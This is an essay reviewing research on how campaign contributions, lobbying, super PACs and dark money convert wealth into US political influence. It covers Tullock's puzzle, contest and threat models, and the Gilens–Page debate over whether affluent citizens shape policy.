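# How far wealth converts into political power: evidence from lobbying and campaign finance

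## How money enters politics

Money in politics is what people, companies and other organisations spend to try to affect elections, laws and government decisions. The United States permits a great deal of this spending. Campaign finance law governs election spending, and lobbying law governs paid efforts to influence officials. Much of the research concerns the United States, partly because American disclosure rules produce better data than most countries have. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) gives this as one reason for limiting its survey to the US.

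Political power here means the ability to change the law, how officials enforce it, or who holds office. Access is only a chance to put one's case to an official, who may do nothing about it. Participation is less still, since millions of people vote, donate and write to their representatives without any one of them altering a result. A company whose chief executive gets half an hour with a senator has access. It has power if the senator then votes differently or the wording of the bill changes. The conversion rate is the amount of change in law, policy or office that a given amount of spending produces. The dispute over money in politics is largely about how high that rate is and what raises or lowers it.

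### The channels and their legal limits

Campaign contributions, the most familiar channel, go directly to a candidate, a party or a political committee, and federal law caps them. For the 2025–26 elections, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. Primaries and general elections count separately, so one person can give up to $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both. An individual may also give up to $44,300 a year to each national party committee, with higher limits for special accounts that pay for conventions, buildings and legal costs. Free goods and services count towards the limits at their usual price.

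A political action committee, or PAC, collects limited donations and gives limited sums to candidates. An established PAC that supports several candidates may give each of them $5,000 per election. Corporations and unions may not give to federal candidates from their own treasuries, and the FEC also lists federal contractors and foreign nationals as prohibited donors. But a company may sponsor a PAC, which raises its money mainly from employees and shareholders, and the company's executives may give as private citizens. Bombardini and Trebbi cite work by the economist Edoardo Teso, who found that corporate directors and executives supply 19% of all federal campaign donations. Their giving to a member of Congress rises by 11% when that member joins a committee relevant to their firm.

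An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate, and there is no limit on its size. Since two court rulings in 2010, corporations and unions have been allowed to fund this spending, and a new kind of committee, the super PAC, has been allowed to raise unlimited sums for it, provided it neither gives to candidates nor coordinates its spending with them. Foreign nationals may not make independent expenditures in federal, state or local elections, according to the FEC. Federal contractors face a narrower ban, on contributions and expenditures in federal elections, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*.

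The rules separating independent from coordinated spending have loosened. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the FEC concluded that door-to-door canvassers' scripts and leaflets do not count as coordinated communications, which let super PACs work much more closely with campaigns on canvassing. America PAC, businessman Elon Musk's super PAC, ran canvassing for Donald Trump's presidential campaign that year.

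Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be an organisation that does not name its own. *How US midterms have cost a record $12bn* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) explains that money can pass through several such organisations before anyone spends it on a campaign. Voters may also not learn who some donors are until after an election, because the last reports due before the November 2026 vote covered only the period to October 14. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 22 super PACs that formed in the final ten weeks and spent about $637 million.

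Undisclosed giving, or "dark money", mostly goes through nonprofits that the tax code classes as social welfare organisations. Individuals and companies may give these nonprofits any amount, and the nonprofits need not publish their donors' names. They may buy political advertising themselves or pass the money to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the nonprofit. The main limit, set by tax law, is that electoral politics may not be their primary activity. The ban on foreign money still applies to their election spending, but outsiders cannot easily check compliance without a public list of donors.

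Lobbying is paid effort to influence officials through meetings, information and drafting, as distinct from giving them money. Anyone may spend any amount on it, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Congress does require lobbyists to register and file quarterly reports that name the client, the issues and the cost. The reports do not show which politicians the lobbyists approached or what they said. People who spend less than 20% of their time on lobbying are also missing from the reports, since the statute does not count them as lobbyists.

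Part of the demand for lobbying comes from Congress, because members vote on far more than they can study with about 15 aides each. The Congressional Research Service, their nonpartisan source of analysis, had 600 staff and a budget of $134 million in 2023. Clients spent about 33 times that budget on federal lobbying the same year. Bombardini and Trebbi add that the service can explain the technical side of a bill but not how a member's constituents will react to a vote for it, and that lobbyists offer both kinds of information, slanted to suit the client.

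Companies and lobbying firms also hire former officials, a practice known as the revolving door. Any employer may hire them, but a former senator must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and a former House member must wait one. Both can immediately advise clients on how to approach Congress. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the firm Alston & Bird in 2005 as a "special policy adviser" to its corporate clients, and the 20% threshold for registering as a lobbyist has since been nicknamed "the Daschle loophole".

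Charitable giving is harder to recognise as a political channel. A company can pay for a clinic or a museum in the district of a legislator whose committee oversees its industry, and the legislator can take some of the credit at the next election. Election law does not cap such gifts. Most corporate charity probably has nothing to do with politics, so measuring this channel requires estimating what share of the giving is political.

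Ballot measures are proposed laws or constitutional amendments that voters decide on directly. In many states, citizens or groups can put one on the ballot by petition, and it is then called an initiative. There is no federal equivalent. Corporations may spend their own funds on ballot measures. The federal limits on gifts to candidates do not apply, and the federal ban on foreign money generally does not either. According to LexBlog, foreign individuals and companies may contribute to a ballot measure committee unless a candidate controls the effort or has very close ties to it. Some states have passed their own bans on foreign money in ballot measure campaigns.

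Finally, a rich person can run for office. Candidates may give or lend their own campaigns as much as they like, except that presidential candidates who accept public funding may spend no more than $50,000 of their own money.

### From spending to law

Political spending benefits the spender only if several things happen in turn. The spender has to use the money to affect an election, gain access to an official or shift public opinion. That effect has to change what officials decide, and their decisions have to become law or change how an agency applies the law. Finally, the new law or the change in how it is applied has to favor the spender.

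A company that gives $5 million to a super PAC in the hope of winning a tax credit may get little for its money. The advertisements may not move voters, or a rival super PAC may match them; Bombardini and Trebbi report that super PACs on the left and right partly cancel each other out. If the company's candidate wins, the new senator may take its calls and still vote against the credit, or may have already favoured it, in which case the money changed nothing. A supportive senator has only one of 100 votes in the Senate, and the bill also needs committee approval, passage in the House and the president's signature. If the credit becomes law, the tax agency may interpret it narrowly, or the company's competitors may claim it too and eliminate its advantage.

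If each of the four links held half the time, independently of the others, the spending would succeed about once in sixteen attempts. But a one-in-sixteen chance at a $100 million credit is worth $6.25 million on average, more than the company paid. Political spending can therefore fail most of the time and still have a high average return, so a high failure rate alone doesn't show whether it is profitable.

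In economic theory, a campaign contribution could work in several ways. It could raise the odds that a friendly candidate wins, or lead candidates to adopt positions that attract donors. It could also affect what officials do once in office, whether by giving the donor access, by tacit exchange (an explicit exchange is bribery, a crime), or as a costly signal, where a firm's willingness to spend makes its claims about a policy more believable. Corporate PACs have tended to give fairly evenly to both parties, which Bombardini and Trebbi take as a sign that companies are not mainly trying to change who wins.

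Some channels of influence skip steps between spending and policy. A self-financed candidate who wins controls one vote without having to persuade an official, and a successful ballot measure becomes law without the legislature. A threat can work without any spending. A legislator who believes that a company will fund a challenger in the next primary may give way before the company spends anything. Studies that compare recorded spending with outcomes will miss this kind of influence because it appears in no filing, and nobody knows how common it is.

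### The scale in 2025 and 2026

OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in US politics, projected that spending on the 2026 midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term, would reach $11.9 billion. The 2022 midterms cost $8.9 billion, or about $10.2 billion after inflation, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026), so the real increase is roughly 17%. Spending by outside groups grew by 85%, to a projected $3.9 billion. That is more than all the House and Senate candidates raised for their own campaigns, which USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026) puts at around $3.56 billion.

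The $11.9 billion total excludes ballot measures and races for governor and state legislatures. It includes at least $1.47 billion from groups that do not have to disclose their donors, already more than in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Hamrick (2026), in *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn’t Buy*. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact counted over $12 billion in political advertising, the first time a midterm has exceeded a presidential cycle. AdImpact's count includes state and local races but covers only advertising, so the two totals overlap and cannot be added together.

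Very few people supply most of the money behind outside spending. Cameron cites an OpenSecrets finding that 1% of donors accounted for 98% of donations to outside groups, and that 100 individuals accounted for 64% of the spending. Al Jazeera calculated that the 50 largest donors gave almost $2.8 billion, equal to nearly a quarter of the projected federal total. Musk gave about $445 million, though he can give any one candidate only $3,500 per election. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Cameron that the midterm "demonstrates the collapse of campaign finance law".

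Corporations account for a small share of election spending. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* counts $646 million in federal corporate political spending, which is a record but only about a twentieth of the projected total. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate money in politics, so it has no obvious reason to undercount.

Business spends much more on lobbying. Bloomberg Government estimates total federal lobbying at about $5.3 billion in 2025. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, compiled from the official filings, puts it at $5.33 billion, up 16% in a year, on behalf of 20,123 client organisations, with a further $4.33 billion reported so far for 2026. The total for the two years is therefore at least $9.66 billion, nearly as much as the federal elections cost. After inflation, however, the 2025 figure only matched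 the previous peak, in 2009, according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*.

Whether these sums are large depends on the comparison. Bombardini and Trebbi added up contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the votes of mobilised employees and the value of political connections for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in 2015–16. The total averaged $7 million per company, or about 0.05% of revenue. The same companies typically spend 5 to 10% of revenue on research or on marketing. But $7 million is not far below what the median chief executive in the index earned, $9.9 million, which few people would call a trivial amount for a company.

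### Three views of what the money buys

Researchers disagree about how much this spending changes the law. Some think it has little influence, because its measured effects on votes and elections are small. They also raise the economist Gordon Tullock's question of why companies don't spend far more if policies worth billions are for sale. Others think wealthy people and organised business largely get the policies they want, even when most citizens want something different. A third group thinks money mainly buys access to policymakers, and that this access changes policy most on issues that few voters follow.

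## The view that money buys little

In 1972, Gordon Tullock asked why donors gave so little to American campaigns, a question known as Tullock's puzzle. Campaigns then cost about $200 million. An ordinary investment of that size might have returned $250 million to $300 million, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. If donors could buy even a small part of that, they should have been giving far more.

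The simplest answer is that the money buys very little. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, made the best-known case for it. They found that the puzzle had survived three decades of rising spending. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Individual industries gave tiny sums compared with what they received:

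| Industry | Contributions, 2000 | Government money at stake | Dollars at stake per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement | about 10,000 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about 6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about 750 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |

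These ratios overstate what donors could have bought. A defence contractor has to build the aircraft the government pays for, so only its profit counts as a gain. Congress would also buy aircraft even if no contractor donated. But if profit were only a tenth of the contracts' value, the defence ratio would still be about 1,000 to one.

Sugar is the most extreme case. In 1985 the House of Representatives voted 267 to 146 to keep the federal sugar subsidy. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 contribution from sugar PACs made a yes vote almost certain, and that without the industry's money the subsidy would have lost by 203 votes to 210. By his estimate, contributions changed 64 votes, which at $3,000 each would cost $192,000. The General Accounting Office later valued the transfer from consumers to sugar producers and processors at $1.1 billion a year, or more than $5 billion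 over five years. That would be about $26,000 of benefit for each dollar spent on the 64 votes.

Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that any market could work this way. If $200,000 brought in even a thousandth of $1 billion a year, the return would still be fivefold, and investors would move money out of factories and into politics. Yet 40% of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and in about a third of industries no firm had one.

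### Who gives, and why

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors give to politics for the same reasons they give to charity or public radio, rather than as an investment: they care about the cause, a friend asked them, or they enjoy taking part. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. Some 21 million people gave an average of about $115 each, and hardly any of them can have expected a personal return.

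However, an average can hide a few very large gifts. If 24,000 of those donors had given $50,000 each, they would have supplied half the money. Candidates relied more on individuals when they needed more money, which is better evidence that small donors mattered. In safe House seats, individuals supplied 48% of the money and PACs 46%. In close races, which cost much more, individuals supplied 60% and PACs 31%, and gifts of less than $500 made up most of the difference.

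PACs also gave much less than the law allowed, so legal limits cannot explain why the totals were so low. The limit was $10,000 per candidate over a two-year election cycle, but the average PAC contribution was $1,700, and only 4% of contributions were at or near the limit. If every active business and union PAC had given the maximum to every member of Congress seeking re-election, the total would have been about $10 billion, 40 times the actual amount.

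Giving also rises with donors' income, as spending on charity does. In 326 elections for governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending grew roughly in proportion to personal income. Once the analysis accounted for income, the size of the state's budget made no difference, although a bigger budget should attract more donations if donors are trying to get a share of it. A sample of 94 top executives from 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income given by the country as a whole.

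Campaign spending remains small relative to the economy. The $11.9 billion projected for the 2026 midterms is about 0.04% of annual output, which is a little over $30 trillion. But the donors have changed since Ansolabehere and colleagues wrote, before super PACs existed. They believed that millions of small gifts protected politicians from depending on interest groups. This part of their argument is now much weaker, because the 50 largest donors supplied the equivalent of nearly a quarter of the projected 2026 total.

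### Contributions and votes in Congress

If donors were buying policy, their contributions should at least change how legislators vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and congressional voting. About three in four estimates either were not statistically significant or had the wrong sign, meaning that legislators who received more money supported the donor less.

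One success in four is still more than chance would produce. If contributions never mattered and the studies had no other faults, only about one estimate in 40 would pass the usual 5% test in the expected direction. But most of the studies didn't properly account for PACs' tendency to give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look powerful. An oil company's PAC, for example, gives to members from oil districts, who would vote for oil anyway.

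To deal with this, Ansolabehere and colleagues ran their own analysis of the House from 1978 to 1994. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, picks 12 to 20 important bills in each Congress and scores every member from 0 to 100 by how often the member votes its way. The researchers related these scores to the corporate and union PAC money that each member received, and tightened the controls in three steps:

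- **Party and district politics.** An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a score at most 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from unions with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points.
- **All lasting features of the district.** Comparing members who had represented the same district removed nearly all of the effect of money.
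- **Each legislator's own leanings.** This version compared members with themselves, asking whether the same person voted differently after receiving more or less money than usual. An extra $60,000 from corporations now moved the score by about a tenth of a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Scores from five other organisations, including a union federation and an environmental group, showed the same pattern. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that members vote according to their own beliefs, their party and their voters, and that money explains little beyond these.

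This is good evidence against the idea that larger contributions make legislators more obedient, but weaker evidence against influence in general. If a donor won a member over during the first campaign and then gave the same amount for 20 years, the method would treat the member's loyalty as a personal leaning. An average over a dozen or more prominent bills can also hide one bought vote on an obscure amendment, and it leaves out what members do before a vote, such as drafting a bill or letting it die in committee. Even on recorded votes, the better-controlled studies did not all agree. Two of the earlier studies also compared legislators with themselves. One found the expected effect in 5 of 50 estimates, and the other, on banking bills, in all six.

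The weak results raise the question of why companies give at all. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that some may earn a return of perhaps 20% on small contributions. Others may want to meet with legislators or help friendly candidates win. Some executives may simply like being part of the Washington establishment.

### What a contest model predicts

Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which rivals spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the standard version. Suppose two sides each value a policy at V. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected profit is Vx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so x = y and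 the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each side therefore spends V/4, and together they spend half the value of the prize. With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)V/n², and the total approaches V as n grows.

Actual spending is far below what the model predicts. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) reports that the sugar programme was worth about $1 billion to the industry in 1998, and that the industry contributed $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. At $1 billion a year, the prize over the cycle was $2 billion, for which the model predicts that each side would spend $500 million. The industry's contributions were less than 1% of that prediction. Interest groups as a whole also spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions. If the sugar industry followed the same pattern, its contributions and lobbying together would still be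 only about 6% of the prediction.

There are two ways to bring the model closer to the facts, and they have opposite implications. One is to assume, as this view does, that money hardly affects who wins. In a more general version of the contest, the chance of winning depends on each side's spending raised to some power, and equal rivals each spend V/4 multiplied by that power. To match what the sugar industry contributed, the power would have to be about 0.006. A side that doubled its spending would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.1%.

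Total spending can also be low when one side has a weak opponent. Suppose an industry has $1 billion at stake, and its only organised critics act as if they had $10 million at stake. In the original model, the industry would spend about $9.8 million, the critics would spend about $98,000, and the industry would win 99% of the time. The industry would spend only about 1% of what it had at stake because it faced so little opposition. Low total spending is therefore compatible with either almost no influence or almost complete control.

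### How influence could be cheap

The sugar programme's opponents were weak. It cost American consumers about $2 billion in 1998, or roughly $7 each, which was too little for any one of them to hire a lobbyist. Each consumer would rather leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. The same problem limits spending by the companies that benefit. Suppose 100 equal-sized firms would share the gains from a tax cut, and each dollar of lobbying would bring the industry $50. A firm that spends a dollar gets back only 50 cents, so it waits for the others to act, and a campaign that would be very profitable for the industry may never happen.

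If free-riding is the main reason for low political spending, industries with a few large firms should spend more than fragmented ones, and firms should spend more on favours they don't have to share. Free-riding is a poor explanation for low spending to win a defence contract that goes to one company.

Returns may also fall quickly as spending rises. A first donation might get a company a meeting with a senator, while a tenth gets it very little, because the senator has limited time and already knows what the company wants. The average return could then be 26,000 to one while the next dollar returned almost nothing, and donors would have no reason to give more. In the 1985 sugar vote, for example, if Stratmann's estimate is right, the industry needed to change only four votes to win by 207 to 206, at a cost of $12,000. The other 60 votes only made the win safer. Where returns fall like this,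 small differences in how much donors give should have little visible effect, even if giving nothing would be a serious mistake. Campaign advertising also seems to have small effects at the margin. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates that an extra $100,000 in a typical House race moved the vote by no more than about one percentage point.

Threats could also keep spending low. In Chamon and Kaplan's "iceberg" theory, a donor combines a small gift with a large threat. Suppose a PAC offers the stronger of two candidates $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. If she refused, she would lose $2,000 and her opponent would gain $10,000, so she has about as much reason to agree as if the PAC had offered her $12,000. Her opponent also has a reason to cooperate, because the PAC could give the stronger candidate another $8,000. The public record would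 show only the $2,000 contribution.

A PAC can use the same reserves to threaten many legislators at once, provided that the threats work. In 1998, 11 sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in hand. Each could have threatened every House winner with a $10,000 gift to their opponent. Those threats would have totaled about $48 million, or 40 times what sugar PACs actually gave in House races. But the PACs held only about $800,000 between them, enough to punish 80 members. If a few hundred legislators had refused together, the PACs could not have carried out most of their threats.

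Chamon and Kaplan estimate that counting threats reduces the ratio of benefits to contributions from about 1,000 to one to about ten to one. The second figure seems too low, because it appears to compare threats over a two-year cycle with one year of benefits. With two years of benefits and only the threats against winners, the ratio is about 40 to one. Threats on this scale would explain much of Tullock's puzzle, but not all of it.

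Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on House elections from 1984 to 1990. It predicts that a PAC that wants a policy and doesn't care which party wins will never give to both candidates in a race, since it could cut both gifts equally and leave the candidates in the same relative position. Standard models predict equal gifts to both sides in very close races. But where the winner took no more than 51% of the vote, only about 7% of the money from such PACs went into gifts that offset each other. These PACs also gave more to candidates who won easily than to candidates in close races, while partisan PACs did the reverse.

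Both findings fit the theory, but neither involves an observed threat. A PAC that only wanted meetings with whoever held the seat would also back one candidate and prefer a sure winner. The tobacco industry's donations are more direct, though anecdotal, evidence of retaliation. Its PACs split their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990. After Democrats backed a series of laws and lawsuits against the industry, the Democratic share fell to 21% by 1998, while total contributions nearly quadrupled. Super PACs, such as the crypto industry's Fairshake, have since made much larger threats possible.

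Spending can also stay low if a donor promises to pay for a vote only when it is decisive. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space and vote by majority on whether to sell it to a developer. Suppose each would lose enjoyment worth $50,000 if it were sold. The developer promises each neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus $50,000 if that vote decides the result.

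If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's own vote changes nothing, so he may as well take the cent. If they split, his yes vote causes the sale, but the developer covers his loss and he is still a cent better off. Voting yes is therefore best in every case, and all three do it. Since no single vote is then decisive, the developer pays only three cents in bribes to get the land. Dal Bó shows that the trick works on a committee of any size under any voting rule short of unanimity.

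In Congress, such a deal could be lawful only as a tacit understanding. It also fails under conditions common in legislatures. Members care how they vote as well as what passes, because constituents can punish a bad vote even on a bill that was certain to pass. Parties let members agree among themselves to refuse the deal. A rival donor could make counter-offers, although Dal Bó finds that even a small cost of entry may keep rivals out.

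*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) presents a later model with simpler promises, in which the cheapest strategy is to make small public offers to a large majority of the members. Each accepts because he expects the proposal to pass whatever he does. Both models predict small payments and comfortable majorities. Congress roughly fits this pattern, but it would also do so if the payments had no effect and the proposals were popular.

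### Adding up the other channels

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks because researchers have counted too little of the money, an argument Bombardini and Trebbi make about corporations. An "influence wheel" in internal documents from the tobacco company Philip Morris shows campaign contributions as one spoke among many, alongside lobbying, grassroots campaigns and public advocacy. A study of PAC contributions alone would miss the rest.

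Some of these channels replace contributions. Walmart has its headquarters and many employees in Arkansas. It gives very little to the state's members of Congress, but they listen to the company because so many of their voters depend on it. Bombardini and Trebbi found in earlier work that interest groups with many voters in a district can offer politicians those votes in place of money. Contributions may therefore be lowest where a company is strongest, and comparing contributions with votes in Congress could show no effect even though the company usually gets its way.

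Bombardini and Trebbi's total of 0.05% of revenue comes from 716 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point after 2000 and were still active in 2015. It has five parts. The first is campaign contributions, including employees' personal donations as well as PAC money, and the second is the amount that companies reported spending on lobbying. The third is 14.3% of the grants from corporate foundations, based on estimates of how much of this giving follows political interests. The fourth is the votes of American employees, which they valued at $145.60 each. The fifth is the hiring of federal officials, which they valued by estimating the government contracts that such hires bring in.

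Employees' votes were the largest part, followed by lobbying and then campaign contributions. The total overstates what companies spent, because they don't pay for their workers' votes, and the contracts that a former official brings in are a benefit of influence, not a cost. Cash spending on politics was therefore even lower than 0.05% of revenue. The median company's total was about $2.6 million, well below the $7 million average.

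Bombardini and Trebbi had to leave out dark money, advertising aimed at the public, and "astroturfing", in which a company pays for a fake grassroots movement. The power company Entergy, for example, spent $55,000 on a campaign in which actors spoke in favor of a proposed power plant at New Orleans city council meetings. No one knows how much companies spend this way. But even if it were nine times as much as everything Bombardini and Trebbi measured, the total for all political spending would be 0.5% of revenue, a tenth of the low end of what these companies typically spend on research or marketing.

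So large companies do not treat politics as a major expense, and uncounted money probably doesn't solve Tullock's puzzle. We cannot tell from the low total whether influence is weak or cheap, because a company that got its way through threats, or because it had no organised opponents, would report the same small sums as one that got nothing. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence on results. Bombardini and Trebbi cite research finding that lobbying has only a small effect on which policies pass but still earns companies substantial returns.

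## The view that the wealthy largely get their way

The best-known evidence that the wealthy largely get their way is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose wishes become law rather than who spends money. They concluded that affluent Americans and business groups have substantial influence over US policy, while average citizens have little or none. Some news reports went further and called the country an oligarchy.

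### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Their data came from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a particular policy change, such as giving the president a line-item veto or building a fence along the whole Mexican border. Gilens and a team of researchers checked whether each change happened within four years of the survey. They dropped 84 proposals that the government had partly adopted, which left 1,779. About a third of these, 588, passed.

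The surveys used different income brackets, so Gilens could not compare their results by bracket directly. For each question, he fitted a curve relating people's support to their income rank and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. Gilens and Page took the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and the 90th to represent the economic elite. They also recorded where 43 interest groups stood on each proposal.

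The last step was a regression, which estimates how much the chance of a policy change rises with one group's support when the other groups' support stays the same. A coefficient of zero means no relationship.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient, each group alone | Coefficient, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

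Proposals that are popular with average citizens pass more often, which is why average citizens look influential in the first column, but the affluent mostly favour the same proposals. Among proposals with the same level of affluent support and the same level of interest-group support, extra support from average citizens made almost no difference to whether a proposal passed, which is what "near zero" influence means. Gilens and Page estimated that a proposal passes about 18% of the time if one in five affluent people favour it, and about 45% of the time if four in five do. With a coefficient of 0.03, the same rise in support among average citizens would add about one percentage point.

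Average citizens can still get much of what they want without having any influence. If they agree with the affluent on nine issues out of ten, and the government always follows the affluent, they get their way 90% of the time, but only as long as the affluent keep agreeing with them. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence".

Even if the estimates are right, the affluent often fail to get the policy changes they want. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, points out that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in which proposals passed. Changes happened 52% of the time when at least 80% of the affluent wanted them, compared with 47% when at least 80% of average citizens did.

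### When the rich and the middle disagree

Unequal influence changes policy only when the rich and the middle want different things, which is seldom. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups (again the 50th and 90th percentiles) agreed on 1,594 of them, or 89.6%. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the rich won 98 and the middle won 87. Chance could easily produce that 53% win rate for the rich.

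The nearly even split does not show equal influence, because the middle started with an advantage. Most proposals fail, so whoever opposes change usually wins, and the middle opposed change in 107 of the 185 disputes. If officials had ignored both groups and every disputed proposal had the same 32% chance of passing, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the rich about 87. Instead, the rich won about 98 and the middle about 87.

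Branham and colleagues make a similar adjustment by looking only at which proposals passed. Proposals that the rich favoured and the middle opposed passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that the middle favoured and the rich opposed. The researchers call the difference statistically significant, but it only just reaches the usual 5% threshold on a one-sided test and would miss it on the more common two-sided test. The disputes also overlap. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy.

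The gap is wider once the poor, at the 10th percentile, come into the comparison:

| Groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Rich only | 91 | 38.5% |
| Middle and poor | 54 | 20.4% |
| Rich and poor | 16 | 31.2% |
| Rich and middle | 97 | 34.0% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

A proposal that only the rich favoured was almost as likely to pass as one that everybody favoured, and nearly twice as likely as one that the middle and the poor favoured but the rich opposed. Some of these groups of proposals are small, and this is the starkest of many possible comparisons, but the difference is probably not due to chance alone. The rich seem to be better at stopping what they dislike than at getting what they want, since most of the proposals they alone favoured still failed.

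In a 2015 exchange with Gilens, the political scientist Peter Enns argued that the middle class usually gets about the same policies as it would if officials followed its wishes instead of those of the affluent. Gilens replied, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, that whether policy matches a group's wishes is a separate question from whether the group influences policy. He also thought the match was too poor to satisfy the middle class. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, accepted that relying on coincidence could be worrying for a democracy, but still disagreed with Gilens about how much coincidence there was.

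### Whether the statistics can separate the groups

The two groups agree so often that the regression has to separate two nearly identical sets of opinions, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Gilens and Page thought part of this was measurement error, because both figures come from the same survey and an oddly worded question distorts both in the same direction. They used 116 sets of similar questions to estimate the error and removed it, which lowered the correlation to 0.78. They say the regression gives implausible results without this correction.

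Bashir tested whether the procedure could produce a near-zero coefficient by accident. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent, and ran the regression on that data. In over 20% of trials, the estimate for average citizens was essentially zero.

Gilens replied that the simulation was at fault. A high correlation makes estimates less precise but does not push them towards zero. Bashir had converted the outcomes to a simple yes or no after setting the coefficients, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to about 0.30. He had then kept only about 5% of the artificial datasets, those in which each group's separate relationship with policy resembled the real one. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1% of trials gave an estimate near zero. This reply refutes the 20% figure, because discarding 19 out of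 20 datasets hides how rarely a true coefficient of 0.41 would produce data like the real data.

The correction for measurement error is a more serious weakness. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) found that the results depend on how much shared error the researcher assumes. Nobody can observe the true amount, and Enns thinks that Gilens and Page's estimate is almost certainly too high.

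Gilens ran a second test in his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, using only the proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. The affluent and the poor differed this much on 723 proposals, and the coefficients were 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns argues that this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

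A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that, among proposals the affluent like more than the poor do, 40% pass when 30% of the poor are in favour, and 50% pass when half are. Among proposals the poor like more, 30% pass when half the poor are in favour, and 40% pass when 70% are. In both sets, proposals with more support from the poor pass more often. But if the sets are equally large and a researcher combines them, the pass rate is 40% at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no influence.

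Enns then created artificial data in which support from the affluent and the poor had exactly the same effect. On these data, Gilens's method gave coefficients of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns adjusted the real data for the difference between the two sets of proposals, the coefficients became 0.31 and 0.33.

This does not prove that the poor have influence, because when Enns made artificial data in which only the affluent mattered, a similar adjustment still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31. Opinions across income groups are too alike to tell from these surveys whose support counts. Enns also treated the public as a single group and found that popular proposals pass more often, even after accounting for interest groups. But the public's opinions correlate at 0.95 with those of the affluent, so this doesn't settle whom officials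 follow either.

The adjustment also leaves one advantage of the affluent unexplained. Among proposals equally popular with the affluent, those that the poor liked less than the affluent did had about twice the odds of passing as those that the poor liked more. Enns's artificial data contained the same tilt, so they describe equal influence only in a narrow sense. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a version of this objection with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), saying that the tilt sounded close to what people had taken from Gilens's work all along.

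Enns answered that the tilt also favoured proposals that most affluent people disliked. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Making such a cut more likely hardly benefits the affluent, since 83% of them did not support it. Enns suspects that others, such as organised interests, the super-rich or politicians themselves, may have wanted measures like this. If so, people at the 90th percentile have less power than Gilens and Page thought, but much richer people may have more.

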